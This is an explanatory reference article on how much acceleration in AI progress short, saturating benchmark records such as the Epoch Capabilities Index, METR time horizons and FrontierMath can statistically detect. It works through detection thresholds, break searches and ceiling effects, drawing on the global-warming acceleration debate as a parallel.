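# How much acceleration in AI progress can short, saturating benchmark records detect?

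## The question, the data and the vocabulary of a test

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare AI models. The dated scores of successive models are the main public evidence of how fast AI is improving. Many people in the field expect AI to improve faster once AI systems do a large share of AI research. If AI had already begun to speed up its own development, would the benchmark record show it yet? That depends on how large the speed-up is and how long it has lasted. It also depends on the record, which covers a few years and a few dozen leading models.

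The question became pressing in November 2026, when METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published the results of eleven weeks inside the AI company Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR had scores for unreleased Anthropic models. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, counts three of them, all better than any public model. Almost nobody else has such access, so outsiders have to judge from the released models alone.

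### The feedback loop and four paths

People expect AI progress to speed up because better models help researchers find more efficient ways to train models, and more efficient training yields better models, which help more. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) expresses this loop in equations. It defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the computing power needed to train a model to a given level. Let E be the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when efficiency rises by one per cent, with researchers and computing power held fixed. Then E = s + r × c, where s is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, r is the effect of models' capabilities on the pace of discovery, and c is the effect of efficiency on those capabilities. If E is above 1, efficiency grows at an ever higher percentage rate and the acceleration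 sustains itself. At exactly 1, growth is exponential, and below 1, the growth rate falls towards zero unless somebody keeps adding researchers or chips.

The usual name for this loop is recursive self-improvement, but in a note for METR, two of the paper's authors point out that some writers use the term for any feedback and others only for growth faster than exponential. A less ambiguous term is "feedback-driven acceleration", which means a rise in the rate of progress that happens because more capable AI speeds up AI research.

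The loop would show in the slope of a chart of capability against time. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) model capability as a straight-line function of the logarithm of training compute, with better algorithms shifting the line upward. Under this model, steady percentage growth in compute and in algorithmic efficiency produces a straight line on the chart, and faster percentage growth produces a steeper one. The invented figures below distinguish four paths. In each, an index rises by 10 points a year to reach 120 in year 2, after which its course may or may not change.

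| Path | What happens from year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 10 points a year, as before | 130 | 140 |
| One-time jump | 10 points gained at once, then 10 points a year | 140 | 150 |
| Lasting change of slope | 20 points a year | 140 | 160 |
| Slope that depends on the level reached | 10 points a year at first, rising by about 1.26 for every point gained | 140 | about 210 |

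In year 3 the last three paths all give a reading of 140. From that reading alone, an observer can tell that the index has risen above the old trend but not which of the three paths it is on, even though their forecasts for the following year differ by 60 points. More readings within the year would help if they were precise enough, because the jump comes early in the year and the level-dependent path does most of its rising late.

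The fourth path can accelerate more or less sharply. Two of the eight curves that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits to benchmark data are examples. On an exponential curve, the slope is proportional to the height above some baseline. On a hyperbolic curve, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), the slope is (y − a)²/b, so it grows with the square of the height above a and becomes infinite at the date t₀. Cunningham and colleagues use the term "intelligence explosion" only for capabilities that go to infinity in finite time.

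Feedback need not produce the fourth path. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only some parts of the work. For instance, if the low-level code that runs on the chips is 50% efficient, AI can at most double its efficiency. The spurt then ends, and the result is close to a one-time jump. Weak feedback may even leave progress on a straight line, by offsetting the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The difference between a jump and a new slope matters for interpreting current models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi grants that anyone who looks only at public models can argue for a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and an unchanged rate otherwise, but he thinks the unreleased models rule this out.

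### Two long series

Any single benchmark is useful for only a short time. Models of different ability all score near 0% if the benchmark is too hard for them and near 100% if it is too easy. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, notes that models improve so quickly that they spend little time in between. To get around this, it combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

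The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Item response theory, as statisticians call it, estimates the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In the version that Epoch AI uses, each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

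A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the slope determines how fast the score changes around that point. In Epoch AI's example, two benchmarks have the same difficulty, 145.4. A model at 145 should score just under 50% on either. A model at 150 should score 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallow slope, and 72% on ARC-AGI, which has a steep one. The capability C is latent, meaning that nobody observes it directly and the fit infers it from all of a model's scores at once. Two models can have taken different tests, as long as enough other models link those tests together. The fit doesn't use release dates or computing power, so any trend over time comes from the scores.

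The index drew on 41 benchmarks in Epoch AI's overview. Epoch AI sets its arbitrary units by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) at 150. A rate of 10 points a year therefore means nothing by itself, but a change from 10 to 20 points a year means that the rate of progress has doubled, provided that a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, which Epoch AI says is true "in theory".

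Tests for acceleration mostly use the frontier series, the small subset of these models that set a new best score when released. Including every model would mix progress at the frontier with releases of small, cheap models that were not built to set records. But using only the frontier series leaves far less data. Ho and colleagues fitted their first version to 1,324 scores from 179 models, whereas Epoch AI's table of models up to December 2025 has only thirteen release dates with a new record from GPT-4 in March 2023, at 125.8, to Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, at 154.0. The table goes back to December 2021, but its early scores are much less certain.

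METR's time horizon is a more tangible measure. It is the length of task, in a skilled human's working time, that a model has a 50% chance of completing. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, or relies on estimates where it has no reliable timings. It then runs each AI model six times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the point where the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon usually works several times faster than the human, and it cannot necessarily do every two-hour job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They are self-contained and have success criteria that a program can check.

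METR plots the horizon on a logarithmic scale, on which every doubling takes up the same height. If the horizon starts at h₀ and doubles every d years, then after t years it is h₀ × 2^(t/d). Its base-2 logarithm is log₂ h₀ + t/d, which plots as a straight line. A constant rate of progress on this chart is therefore exponential growth, and acceleration means a shorter doubling time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, put the doubling time since 2019 at about seven months. At that rate, the horizon doubles about 1.7 times a year and so grows a little more than threefold. Doubling the rate would mean a doubling time of three and a half months.

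The series starts with GPT-2 in 2019, so it covers a longer period than the ECI's frontier series, but it has hardly any more data points. METR's original task set gave horizons for 33 models, 17 of which set records. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, it re-estimated only 14 models, 11 of which set records, and kept the old values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to cover the years before 2023. The larger set also has a ceiling, which METR puts at about 16 hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is a further update for METR, published in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report in MIT Technology Review, the update adds tasks that take humans far longer than the original ones, as well as more open-ended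 tasks.

The two series can be compared because the ECI roughly tracks the logarithm of the time horizon. When the index was launched, a five-point gain corresponded to about one doubling of the horizon. But many of the same models appear in both series, so agreement between them is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated measurements.

### Power, false positives and the smallest detectable change

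Suppose that parents mark their child's height on a door frame. A long row of marks shows that the child has been growing 6 centimetres a year, and the parents wonder whether a growth spurt has begun. Each mark is off by about a centimetre because the child slouches or the pencil slips (strictly, the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 centimetre). The parents compare two marks made a year apart. Even at the old rate, the errors could easily make 6 centimetres of growth look like 7 or 8, so the parents decide to announce a spurt only if the marks are more than 8.3 centimetres apart. A child growing at the old rate would exceed that distance one time in twenty.

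That one in twenty, or 5%, is the significance level of their test. The false positive rate is how often they announce a spurt when there is none. The two numbers agree only if the parents stick to the procedure. If they look back over the whole row of marks for the steepest year and test that one, their false positive rate will be far above 5%. Tests for acceleration run the same risk when researchers use the data to choose the break, the date at which the trend may change slope. Ho and colleagues use a procedure that fits two straight segments, selects the break from the data and reports an acceleration if the second slope exceeds the first by a set ratio. They measured its false positive rate by running it on artificial data that contained no acceleration.

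Now suppose that the spurt is real and the child is growing at 8 centimetres a year. The marks will pass the 8.3-centimetre line only about 41% of the time. This is the test's statistical power, the chance that it detects a spurt of that size when the spurt is real. Researchers conventionally want a power of 80%, which here requires a true rate of about 9.5 centimetres a year. The smallest spurt that the parents can reliably detect is therefore 3.5 centimetres a year on top of the original 6. If they compare marks only six months apart, the errors stay the same size but the growth has half as long to build up, so the smallest detectable spurt doubles to 7 centimetres a year.

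The minimum detectable acceleration in AI progress is the smallest acceleration that a test has 80% power to detect at the 5% significance level. It shrinks with more releases, more precise scores and more time after the break.

Low power also makes positive results less trustworthy. If 100 of 1,000 children are growing at 8 centimetres a year and the rest at 6, the parents' rule picks out about 41 of the 100 and 45 of the other 900. More than half of the children it picks out are therefore not having a growth spurt, even though the significance level is 5%.

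### Not detected, excluded, explained

If the two marks are 6.5 centimetres apart, the parents don't announce a spurt, but they haven't shown that there is none. Allowing for the same one-in-twenty risk of error, the measurement is compatible with true rates of up to about 8.8 centimetres a year. They can rule out a spurt to 10 centimetres a year, but not one to 8, which their test would probably have missed.

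Failing to detect an acceleration is different from excluding one, and any claim to have excluded one needs to specify its size. A benchmark series excludes a doubling of the rate of progress only if the highest rate compatible with the data is less than double the old rate. Epoch AI made this distinction in its study of the eight curves. A single straight line fitted best on an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark, but Epoch AI noted that only about a year of data came before the suspected break, which left "limited statistical power to detect a break".

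Detecting an acceleration does not show what caused it. AI progress can speed up because companies buy more chips, find a new training method, hire more people or concentrate on the kinds of task that benchmarks contain. In its work at Anthropic, METR used the benchmark index to estimate the size of the acceleration. To investigate the cause, it used data on training and computing power and interviews with staff, and from these it estimated that the use of AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. METR called that number very uncertain, and Infobae reports that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR had found most useful.

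A slope that kept rising with the level of capability would be the pattern most suggestive of feedback, but it would not prove that AI was contributing to the research. Cunningham and colleagues describe a second loop, in which better models earn more revenue, the revenue pays for more computing power, and the computing power yields better models. That loop could bend the curve upward in much the same way even if AI did none of the research.

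## How large an acceleration a short series can reveal

Anyone looking for an acceleration in a benchmark series has to estimate both the old and the new growth rate from the same short record, whereas the parents at the door frame knew the old rate from a long row of marks and only had to measure the new one. The formulas and worked figures in this section are this reference's own calculations unless attributed to a source.

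Climate scientists have the same problem. Global temperature has risen by about 0.2°C a decade since the 1970s, and they disagree about whether the rise has recently accelerated. Their debate has covered the statistics in more depth than the debate about AI has, and several of the tests and warnings below come from it.

### The standard error of an acceleration

Suppose n models appear at even intervals over T years, and each score differs from the true trend by an independent random error with standard deviation s. An analyst fits a curve by least squares, choosing the one with the smallest sum of squared differences from the scores.

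A straight line can fit part of any curve, and only the part it can't fit carries information about acceleration. The standard error of an acceleration term is therefore s divided by the square root of the summed squares of that leftover part over all n readings.

Take steady curvature first, y = a + bt + ct². The slope is b + 2ct, so it rises by 2c every year. If t runs from −T/2 to T/2, the straight line closest to t² is the constant T²/12, and the leftover part is t² − T²/12. Its average square over the record is T⁴/180. With n readings, the standard error of c is s/√(nT⁴/180), or

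13.4 s / (√n · T²).

Now suppose that the slope changes at a known date and then stays at its new value. The extra term is zero before that date and grows in proportion to the time elapsed after it. If a fraction f of the record lies after the change, the average square of the leftover part is T²f³(1 − f)³/3. The standard error of the change in slope is

1.73 s / (√n · T · (f(1 − f))^1.5).

Both formulas replace a sum over separate readings with an integral, which for two dozen readings is accurate to within about a tenth.

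The minimum detectable acceleration is 2.8 times the standard error. A test at the 5% level detects a change when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For the estimate to pass that threshold four times in five, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. This test is two-sided, so it can also detect a slowdown. The parents' test looked only for a spurt, which lowers the multiplier to about 2.5, but a one-sided test is hard to justify when the suspicion of a spurt came from the same data. *A recent surge in global warming is not detectable yet* (Beaulieu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2024) used two-sided tests because testing only for an increase that the same observations suggested tends to overstate its significance.

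### Twenty-four models in 2.4 years

Suppose 24 models appear over 2.4 years, with a noise of 1 index point, while the index rises 15 points a year, close to Epoch AI's estimate for the ECI since April 2024. The other assumptions make an acceleration easier to detect than it would be in the real data. The real frontier series had only thirteen record dates in a slightly longer period, and Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals for the best models of late 2025 are between 3 and 8 points wide. Every threshold below is proportional to the noise, so 2 points of noise would double it.

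For a change halfway through the record, f(1 − f) is 0.25 and the standard error is 1.73/(4.90 × 2.4 × 0.125), or 1.18 points a year. Multiplying by 2.8 gives 3.3, so the test would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 15 to 18.3 points a year. A more recent change would have to be larger to have the same chance of being detected.

| Time since the change | Minimum detectable change in slope (points a year) | As a share of the base rate |
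|---|---|---|
| 14.4 months (mid-record) | 3.3 | 22% |
| 9 months | 4.1 | 28% |
| 6 months | 6.2 | 41% |
| 3 months | 14.5 | 96% |

The test can reliably detect a three-month-old change only if it nearly doubled the rate of progress. This is because only two or three models have come out since the change, and faster progress has had little time to lift them above the old trend line.

A longer history before the change would barely help. If m models appear each year and the change is A years old, the standard error is 1.73 s/(√m · A^1.5 · (1 − f)^1.5). The length of that history affects only f, which approaches zero as the history grows. At ten models a year, even an endless history would lower the threshold for a three-month-old change only from 14.5 to 12.3 points a year. Waiting another three months for new releases would lower it from 14.5 to 5.9. In this example, a 50% increase becomes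 detectable after about five months and a 20% increase after about eleven.

Steady curvature is harder to detect than a break in the middle. The standard error of c is 13.4/(4.90 × 5.76), or 0.475, so the smallest detectable c is 1.33. With that curvature, the slope increases by 6.4 points a year between the start and end of the record, for instance from about 12 to about 18. So large an increase is only just detectable because a straight line still fits the curve closely. The curve departs from its best straight-line fit by 1.3 points at the two ends and 0.6 points in the middle, while single scores are typically off by 1 point.

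Here too, lengthening the record helps more than adding models. At a constant release rate, n grows in proportion to T, so the standard error of c is proportional to T^−2.5. Doubling the length of the record divides the standard error by 5.7. To get the same improvement within the original 2.4 years, AI companies would have to release 32 times as many models.

### From curvature to a date of divergence

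Feedback-driven acceleration wouldn't follow a parabola exactly. Its shape follows from the number E of Cunningham and colleagues, the percentage by which the pace of new improvements rises when algorithmic efficiency rises by one per cent. Hold researchers and computing power fixed, and let efficiency A improve at a pace proportional to A^E. Its percentage growth rate is then proportional to A^(E − 1). The index gains a fixed number of points each time efficiency multiplies by a fixed factor, so the growth rate, and with it the slope of the index, is an exponential function of the index itself:

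y′ = r · exp(ky).

Here y is the number of points gained since the start, y′ is the slope, and r is the slope at the start. Because k is proportional to E − 1, it is positive only if the feedback is strong enough to sustain itself.

To solve the equation, divide both sides by exp(ky) and integrate from the start. This gives (1 − exp(−ky))/k = rt, and so

y = −ln(1 − krt)/k.

The slope is r/(1 − krt), which grows without limit as t approaches 1/(kr). An observer in the middle of the process doesn't know r or k but can estimate the current slope and the current curvature. Differentiating the slope gives y″ = k(y′)². The time left until the slope diverges is 1/(ky′), which is the same as y′/y″. Because y″ is twice the quadratic coefficient c,

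time left = slope / (2c).

Suppose that the slope is now 15 points a year and that it doubles with every 50 points gained. Then k is ln 2/50, or 0.0139, c is 0.0139 × 15²/2, or 1.56, and the time left is 15/3.12, or 4.8 years. The arithmetic of doublings gives the same answer. The first 50 points take 2.4 years, at the end of which the slope is 30. The next 50 points take 1.2 years, the 50 after that take 0.6 years, and so on, for a total of 4.8 years. (No real index would follow the curve to the end, since some limit on chips, experiments or the benchmarks would intervene.)

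The record of 24 models could establish such a date only roughly. If the analyst estimated these values, a slope of 15 and a c of 1.56, for the middle of the record, a standard error of 0.475 would give c a 95% range of 0.63 to 2.49. The divergence could then come anywhere from 3 to 12 years after the middle of the record, or about 2 to 11 years after the last reading. If the estimate of c were below 0.93, the range would include zero, so there would be no latest date.

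The detection threshold, a c of 1.33, corresponds to a divergence 5.6 years after the middle of the record, or 4.4 years after its end. Feedback that would lead to a later divergence has less than an 80% chance of producing detectable curvature in such a record. A chart that looks straight is therefore compatible with a slope that would become infinite in five or six years.

Curvature alone also doesn't determine the date, because the formula depends on the assumed law. On the hyperbolic curve of the previous section, y = a + b/(t₀ − t), the time left is slope/c, twice as long as the earlier formula gives, so the same slope of 15 and c of 1.56 would put the divergence 9.6 years away. An exponential curve with the same slope and curvature would never diverge at a finite date. These curves nearly coincide over 2.4 years, so we have to choose between them mostly on theory.

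Even the simpler question of whether the slope changed at once or gradually is hard to answer with these data. After a straight-line trend is removed, a break in the middle of the record and steady curvature leave almost the same pattern, with a correlation of 0.97. An analyst can test for a break by including both terms in the fit, but the standard error of the break is then four times as large. In the example, a change of 3.3 points a year is enough to show that the rate has not been constant, but showing that it jumped rather than drifted upward takes a change of about 13 points a year at a known date.

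Vera-Valdés (2026), in *Detecting acceleration in global mean temperature using supralinear trends*, proves that if the true trend bends smoothly upward, a test for a break will return a break date given enough data, even though nothing happened on that date. Analysts of AI progress like to match a break to an event, such as the arrival of a new training method, but feedback that had been building up all along could produce the same break.

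### What raises the thresholds

The thresholds so far assume independent errors, a known date and a single test. Benchmark records usually violate all three assumptions.

Errors are correlated when scores above the trend tend to have neighbours that are also above it. One likely source is the mix of companies, because if one company sets several records in a row, their scores may all fall on the same side of the trend. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their framework predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which involves images. Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

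If each error carries over a fraction φ of the one before it, the standard error in a long series is multiplied by √((1 + φ)/(1 − φ)), which is about 1.7 for a correlation of 0.5 between neighbouring errors. With only 24 readings, the factor is smaller. For a change in the middle of the series it is about 1.5, which raises the threshold from 3.3 to about 5 points a year. For a change three months before the end it is about 1.2, because so few readings come after the change, and the threshold rises from 14.5 to about 17 points a year.

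An analyst who overlooks the correlation will use the smaller standard error and report too many accelerations. In the mid-record case, a nominal 5% test would have a false positive rate of about 20%. Beaulieu and colleagues fitted trends to the HadCRUT temperature series, which starts in 1850, and found no change of trend after the early 1970s when they allowed for correlation. When they treated the errors as independent, the same kind of fit produced further changes in 2000 and 2012, the second an acceleration. Standard corrections may also be too weak. Vera-Valdés used standard errors that already allow for correlation, simulated the test with realistic errors, and found that the estimate had to exceed 2.5 to 2.6 standard errors, instead of 1.96, to keep the false positive rate at 5%.

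Analysts rarely know the date of a change in advance, and choosing it from the data produces extra false positives. Epoch AI tried 5,000 candidate dates for its ECI series.

The standard remedy is a test that economists call the Quandt likelihood ratio or sup-F test. Triacca and Pasini explain in *Recent Structural Breaks in Global Temperature Series* (2026) that it computes an F statistic for every candidate date, which measures how much a break at that date improves the fit. It then compares the largest of these values with a threshold set for the largest value rather than a typical one. Donald Andrews worked out the distribution of this maximum for large samples, and researchers can simulate it for short series. Beaulieu and colleagues generated 100,000 artificial temperature series with no acceleration, searched each one for its best break and recorded how strong that break looked. For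 54 annual readings, the critical value was 3.11 standard errors, compared with 2.01 for a date fixed in advance.

If the same critical value held for the 24 models, the multiplier would rise from 2.8 to about 3.95, raising every threshold in the table by about 40%. To be detected, a mid-record change would have to reach 4.7 points a year, and a change three months old would have to reach 20. Correlated errors would raise these thresholds further, to roughly 7 and 24.

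The search also can't place a break near either end of the record. Estimates based on a handful of readings are unstable, so analysts exclude those dates. Excluding 15% of the record at each end, a common choice, would prevent the test from placing a break in the last 4.3 months of the 2.4 years, however large the acceleration. Epoch AI's search excluded the first and last 10% of release dates. Such a rule does little harm in a study of the past, but it seriously hampers anyone watching for an acceleration that has just begun.

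People who watch for an acceleration also test again after every major release, and each test is another chance for noise to produce a false positive. Because successive tests share most of their data, the chance of at least one false positive grows more slowly than it would with independent tests. If an analyst first tests for curvature after the fourteenth model of the example and repeats the test after each of the next ten, always at the 5% level, that chance is roughly one in five. Since people publish when they find something, the public may hear only about the test that gave a significant result.

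A stricter threshold for the whole sequence of tests can correct for this. Vera-Valdés repeated his tests on 432 windows, all starting in 1970 and each ending a month later than the one before. He set the critical value so that, if warming were steady, the largest result in the whole sequence would exceed it only 5% of the time. A single test on the data up to 2025 found significant acceleration in all five main temperature datasets. After the correction for repeated testing, his preferred curve showed acceleration in three of them, first detected between mid-2023 and mid-2024, but not yet in HadCRUT or Berkeley Earth.

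Ho and colleagues did not include such corrections in their search for accelerations in AI capabilities. They call their method ad hoc and suggest that techniques from time-series analysis or sequential testing might make it more reliable.

### The dispute over global warming

We can check the formulas against the climate record. Beaulieu and colleagues looked for an acceleration in the HadCRUT data from 1970 to 2023. They found the largest difference in slope with a break in 2012, with warming of 0.019°C a year before it and 0.029°C a year after it. The standard error of that difference was 0.0065°C a year. For 54 annual readings with a noise of 0.097°C, 11 of them after the break, the formula for a slope change also gives 0.0065°C a year.

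The estimated increase was 53%, which matters a great deal if it is real. But because the period after the break was short and the break date was searched for, the increase would have had to be about 107% to be significant. Their paper uses "detectable" to mean just significant, and a true increase of that size would give a significant result about half the time. For 80% power, the standard used in the calculations above, the true increase would have to be about 137%. They also calculated that, for an acceleration that began in 2010, the threshold for significance would fall from 84% in 2024 to 58% in 2030 and 39% in 2040.

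Grant Foster and Stefan Rahmstorf tried to reduce the noise instead of waiting. Foster told Carbon Brief (*Pace of global warming has nearly doubled since 2015, study says*) that researchers agreed the rate of warming was higher than before but "couldn't prove that statistically". In *Global Warming Has Accelerated Significantly*, he and Rahmstorf estimated how much El Niño, volcanic eruptions and the sun had contributed to each month's temperature and subtracted those amounts. Their tests still fell short of 95% confidence on the unadjusted data, even with 2024 included, but after the adjustment the break test found a change in 2013 or 2014 with over 99% confidence in all five datasets.

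This result depends on the accuracy of the subtraction. Lenssen (2026), in *How robust is our accelerometer?*, considers the methods generally sound but points out that the tests treat the adjustment as exact. An error in the estimated effect of El Niño could leave some natural warmth in the last few years, where it would affect the slope most. Triacca and Pasini, in a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, objected instead that the model of the correlated errors was inadequate. When they repeated the analysis with a better model, the acceleration in the adjusted data remained significant at the 1% level in every dataset. In the unadjusted data, only one dataset out of five passed the 5% level. Robert Lund, one of the statisticians behind the 2024 paper, was still unsure about the acceleration when he spoke to Live Science for *The warming trend nearly doubled after 2014*.

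The evidence for a faster rate is stronger than it was in 2024, but it depends heavily on the adjustment. An equivalent adjustment for AI would need independent measurements of whatever makes one model's score too high or too low, such as differences in how evaluators run the tests. Subtracting the effect of training compute would change the question, because compute is one of the things that drive AI progress, and feedback may partly work through it. El Niño, by contrast, comes and goes independently of the long-term trend.

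Researchers who agree that warming has accelerated can still disagree about the present rate. Foster and Rahmstorf fitted both a parabola and a broken line to the adjusted NASA data. Both fits rejected constant warming, but the estimated current rate was 0.27°C a decade with the parabola and 0.36°C with the broken line. They conclude that the parabola is good for testing whether warming has accelerated but poor for estimating the current rate.

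A change can also show up in part of the data before it does in the average. *Spatial emergence of acceleration in global warming* (2026) reports that acceleration became detectable earlier in some regions, particularly at high latitudes, than in the global mean. Similarly, if AI systems mainly speed up work on coding and other tasks that a program can check, an index of those tasks may show acceleration well before a general index does. But an analyst who tests twenty separate skills for acceleration, each at the 5% level, should expect about one false positive.

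## What is lost when models approach a benchmark's ceiling

The calculations so far gave every score the same error of 1 index point, but real errors vary. A test of 100 questions measures a model's capability fairly precisely if the model gets about half of them right, but very poorly if it gets nearly all of them right. The newest models tend to score closest to full marks, and evidence of a recent acceleration depends most on their scores.

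### How precisely a score measures capability

In the ECI's formula, p = 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))), the expected score p depends on the model's capability C and on the benchmark's difficulty D and steepness a. Suppose the benchmark has N questions. Another N questions of the same kind would give a slightly different score, and the variance of that score is p(1 − p)/N. To turn an error in the score into an error in C, we divide by the slope of the curve, which is a·p(1 − p). The variance of the estimate of C is therefore 1/(N·a²·p(1 − p)). Statisticians call the inverse of this variance the information that the test gives about C:

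N · a² · p(1 − p).

Near the ceiling, chance moves the score less, but the slope flattens faster, so the estimate of capability gets worse.

| Score | Information, compared with a score of 50% | Standard error of C, compared with a score of 50% | Questions needed to match 100 questions at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.0 | 100 |
| 90% | 36% | 1.7 | 278 |
| 95% | 19% | 2.3 | 526 |
| 99% | 4% | 5.0 | 2,525 |

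Epoch AI's example scores for ARC-AGI imply a steepness of about 0.2 per index point. With that steepness, 100 questions give a standard error of 1 point for a model that scores 50%, the same noise assumed in the previous section, and 2.3 points for a model that scores 95%. In the example of 24 models, a three-month-old change of slope had to reach 14.5 points a year to be reliably detectable. If the few models released after the change all score around 95%, the change has to reach about 29 points a year, which would almost triple the rate of progress.

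These figures are optimistic because they account only for chance in which questions are on the test. Ho and colleagues note that scores can also level off below 100% because the benchmark itself contains errors. If the answer key is wrong for 5 of the 100 questions, a perfect model scores 95%. The formula would place it about 15 points above the benchmark's difficulty and would place every later model there too, however much better it was.

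The formula is symmetrical, so a score of 1% is as uninformative as a score of 99%. Most of the available scores on the newest benchmarks lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that their method overestimates the difficulty of those benchmarks as a result.

### Faster progress shortens the record

Solving the formula for capability gives a(C − D) = ln(p/(1 − p)). The right-hand side is the log-odds of the score. It is −2.2 at a score of 10%, zero at 50% and 2.2 at 90%. A benchmark therefore stays between 10% and 90% while a·C rises by 4.4, and if C rises at a steady rate, this takes

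4.4/(a × rate) years.

With a steepness of 0.2 and progress of 15 points a year, the window lasts about 18 months. At 30 points a year, it lasts about 9 months. If ten leading models appear each year, the number of useful readings drops from about 15 to about 7, so an acceleration leaves less data with which to detect it.

Suppose the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year just as the best models reach 50%. The benchmark then has about nine months of useful history before the change and only four and a half months after it. With eleven models in that window, 100 questions, and no error except sampling error from the questions, the previous section's method gives a minimum detectable change of about 16 points a year. The doubling adds only 15, so it has slightly less than an 80% chance of being detected before the benchmark is nearly saturated.

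A shallower benchmark would last longer. WeirdML's steepness in Epoch AI's example is about 0.08, which gives a window of more than three and a half years at the old rate of progress. But information depends on the square of the steepness, so each reading gives only about a sixth as much information as one from the steeper benchmark. Combining benchmarks into one index, as the ECI does, avoids this trade-off but introduces other problems.

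### FrontierMath Tier 4

Tier 4 is the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports a best score of about 5% when Tier 4 launched in July 2025. The best score was about 48% by May 2026, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% that September, fourteen months after the launch.

In log-odds, these scores are −2.9, −0.1 and 3.7. The log-odds rose by 0.29 a month over the first ten months and by 0.95 a month over the next four. If the formula holds, log-odds on a single benchmark rise in proportion to capability, so the rate of progress appears to have more than tripled.

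The difference between the two monthly gains is too large to attribute to chance in the choice of questions. If we treat the problems as random draws, it is about 2.4 standard errors, which is significant at the 5% level. But that test wrongly assumes that all three scores measure the same thing.

Epoch AI published a corrected version of FrontierMath in June 2026, between the second score and the third. The correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems and cut Tier 4 from 50 problems to 43. An error can make a problem impossible to get right, because the marking program rejects the correct answer. If this was true of a fifth of the old Tier 4 problems, the 48% scored in May would correspond to 60% of the problems that a system could get right. More of the progress would then have come before May, and the apparent speed-up would shrink to a factor of 2.7. The difference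 would be 1.8 standard errors, which is not significant. If 42% of the old problems were impossible, the factor would be 1.4. That is an extreme case rather than an estimate, since the 42% covers all of FrontierMath and many errors may have been harmless, but it shows that a correction on this scale could produce most of the apparent acceleration.

The May score also came from a different kind of system. The calculation understates the speed-up if that system got better performance from its underlying model than the July and September setups did from theirs, and overstates it if the system got worse performance.

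The last score, 97.6% on 43 problems, amounts to one failure. With two failures, the log-odds would be 3.0 and the speed-up 2.7. With none, the log-odds would be infinite and no rate could be calculated. (QbitAI reports that Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.) The result also depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. As the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues, a small rise in a benchmark score can reflect a large gain in capability, or the opposite. If the hardest Tier 4 problems are only slightly harder than the typical ones, a model that can solve most of them is close to solving all of them, and the final rise required less progress than the change in log-odds implies.

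The three scores show that AI systems became far better at these problems within fourteen months, but we can't tell from them whether the improvement was faster after May than before.

### METR's sixteen-hour ceiling

METR's time horizon has a ceiling even though it has no maximum score. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take a human 16 hours or longer, and according to METR, none takes more than 30. For the best models, the estimate of that length therefore depends largely on how the fitted curve extends beyond the shorter tasks.

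The curve relating success rate to task length is also shallow. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which copied the values from METR's data file in October 2026, gives Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes. On a curve with that slope, a model with a 12-hour horizon should complete about 43% of 20-hour tasks, and a model with a 24-hour horizon about 53%. With five such tasks, the expected difference is half a task. Running each task several times helps less than one might expect, because a given model always succeeds or always fails at many tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours and always failed at another third.

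The confidence intervals are correspondingly wide. The last column of the table below converts their width into months of progress, assuming a doubling time of four months, which is close to the 131 days that METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives for models since 2023. The first three rows come from Metavert and the last from METR's own figures.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings | Width in months of progress |
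|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 1.9 | 8 |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours | 3.3 to 13.6 hours | 2.0 | 8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours | 5.3 to 60.6 hours | 3.5 | 14 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (added May 2026) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 2.7 | 11 |

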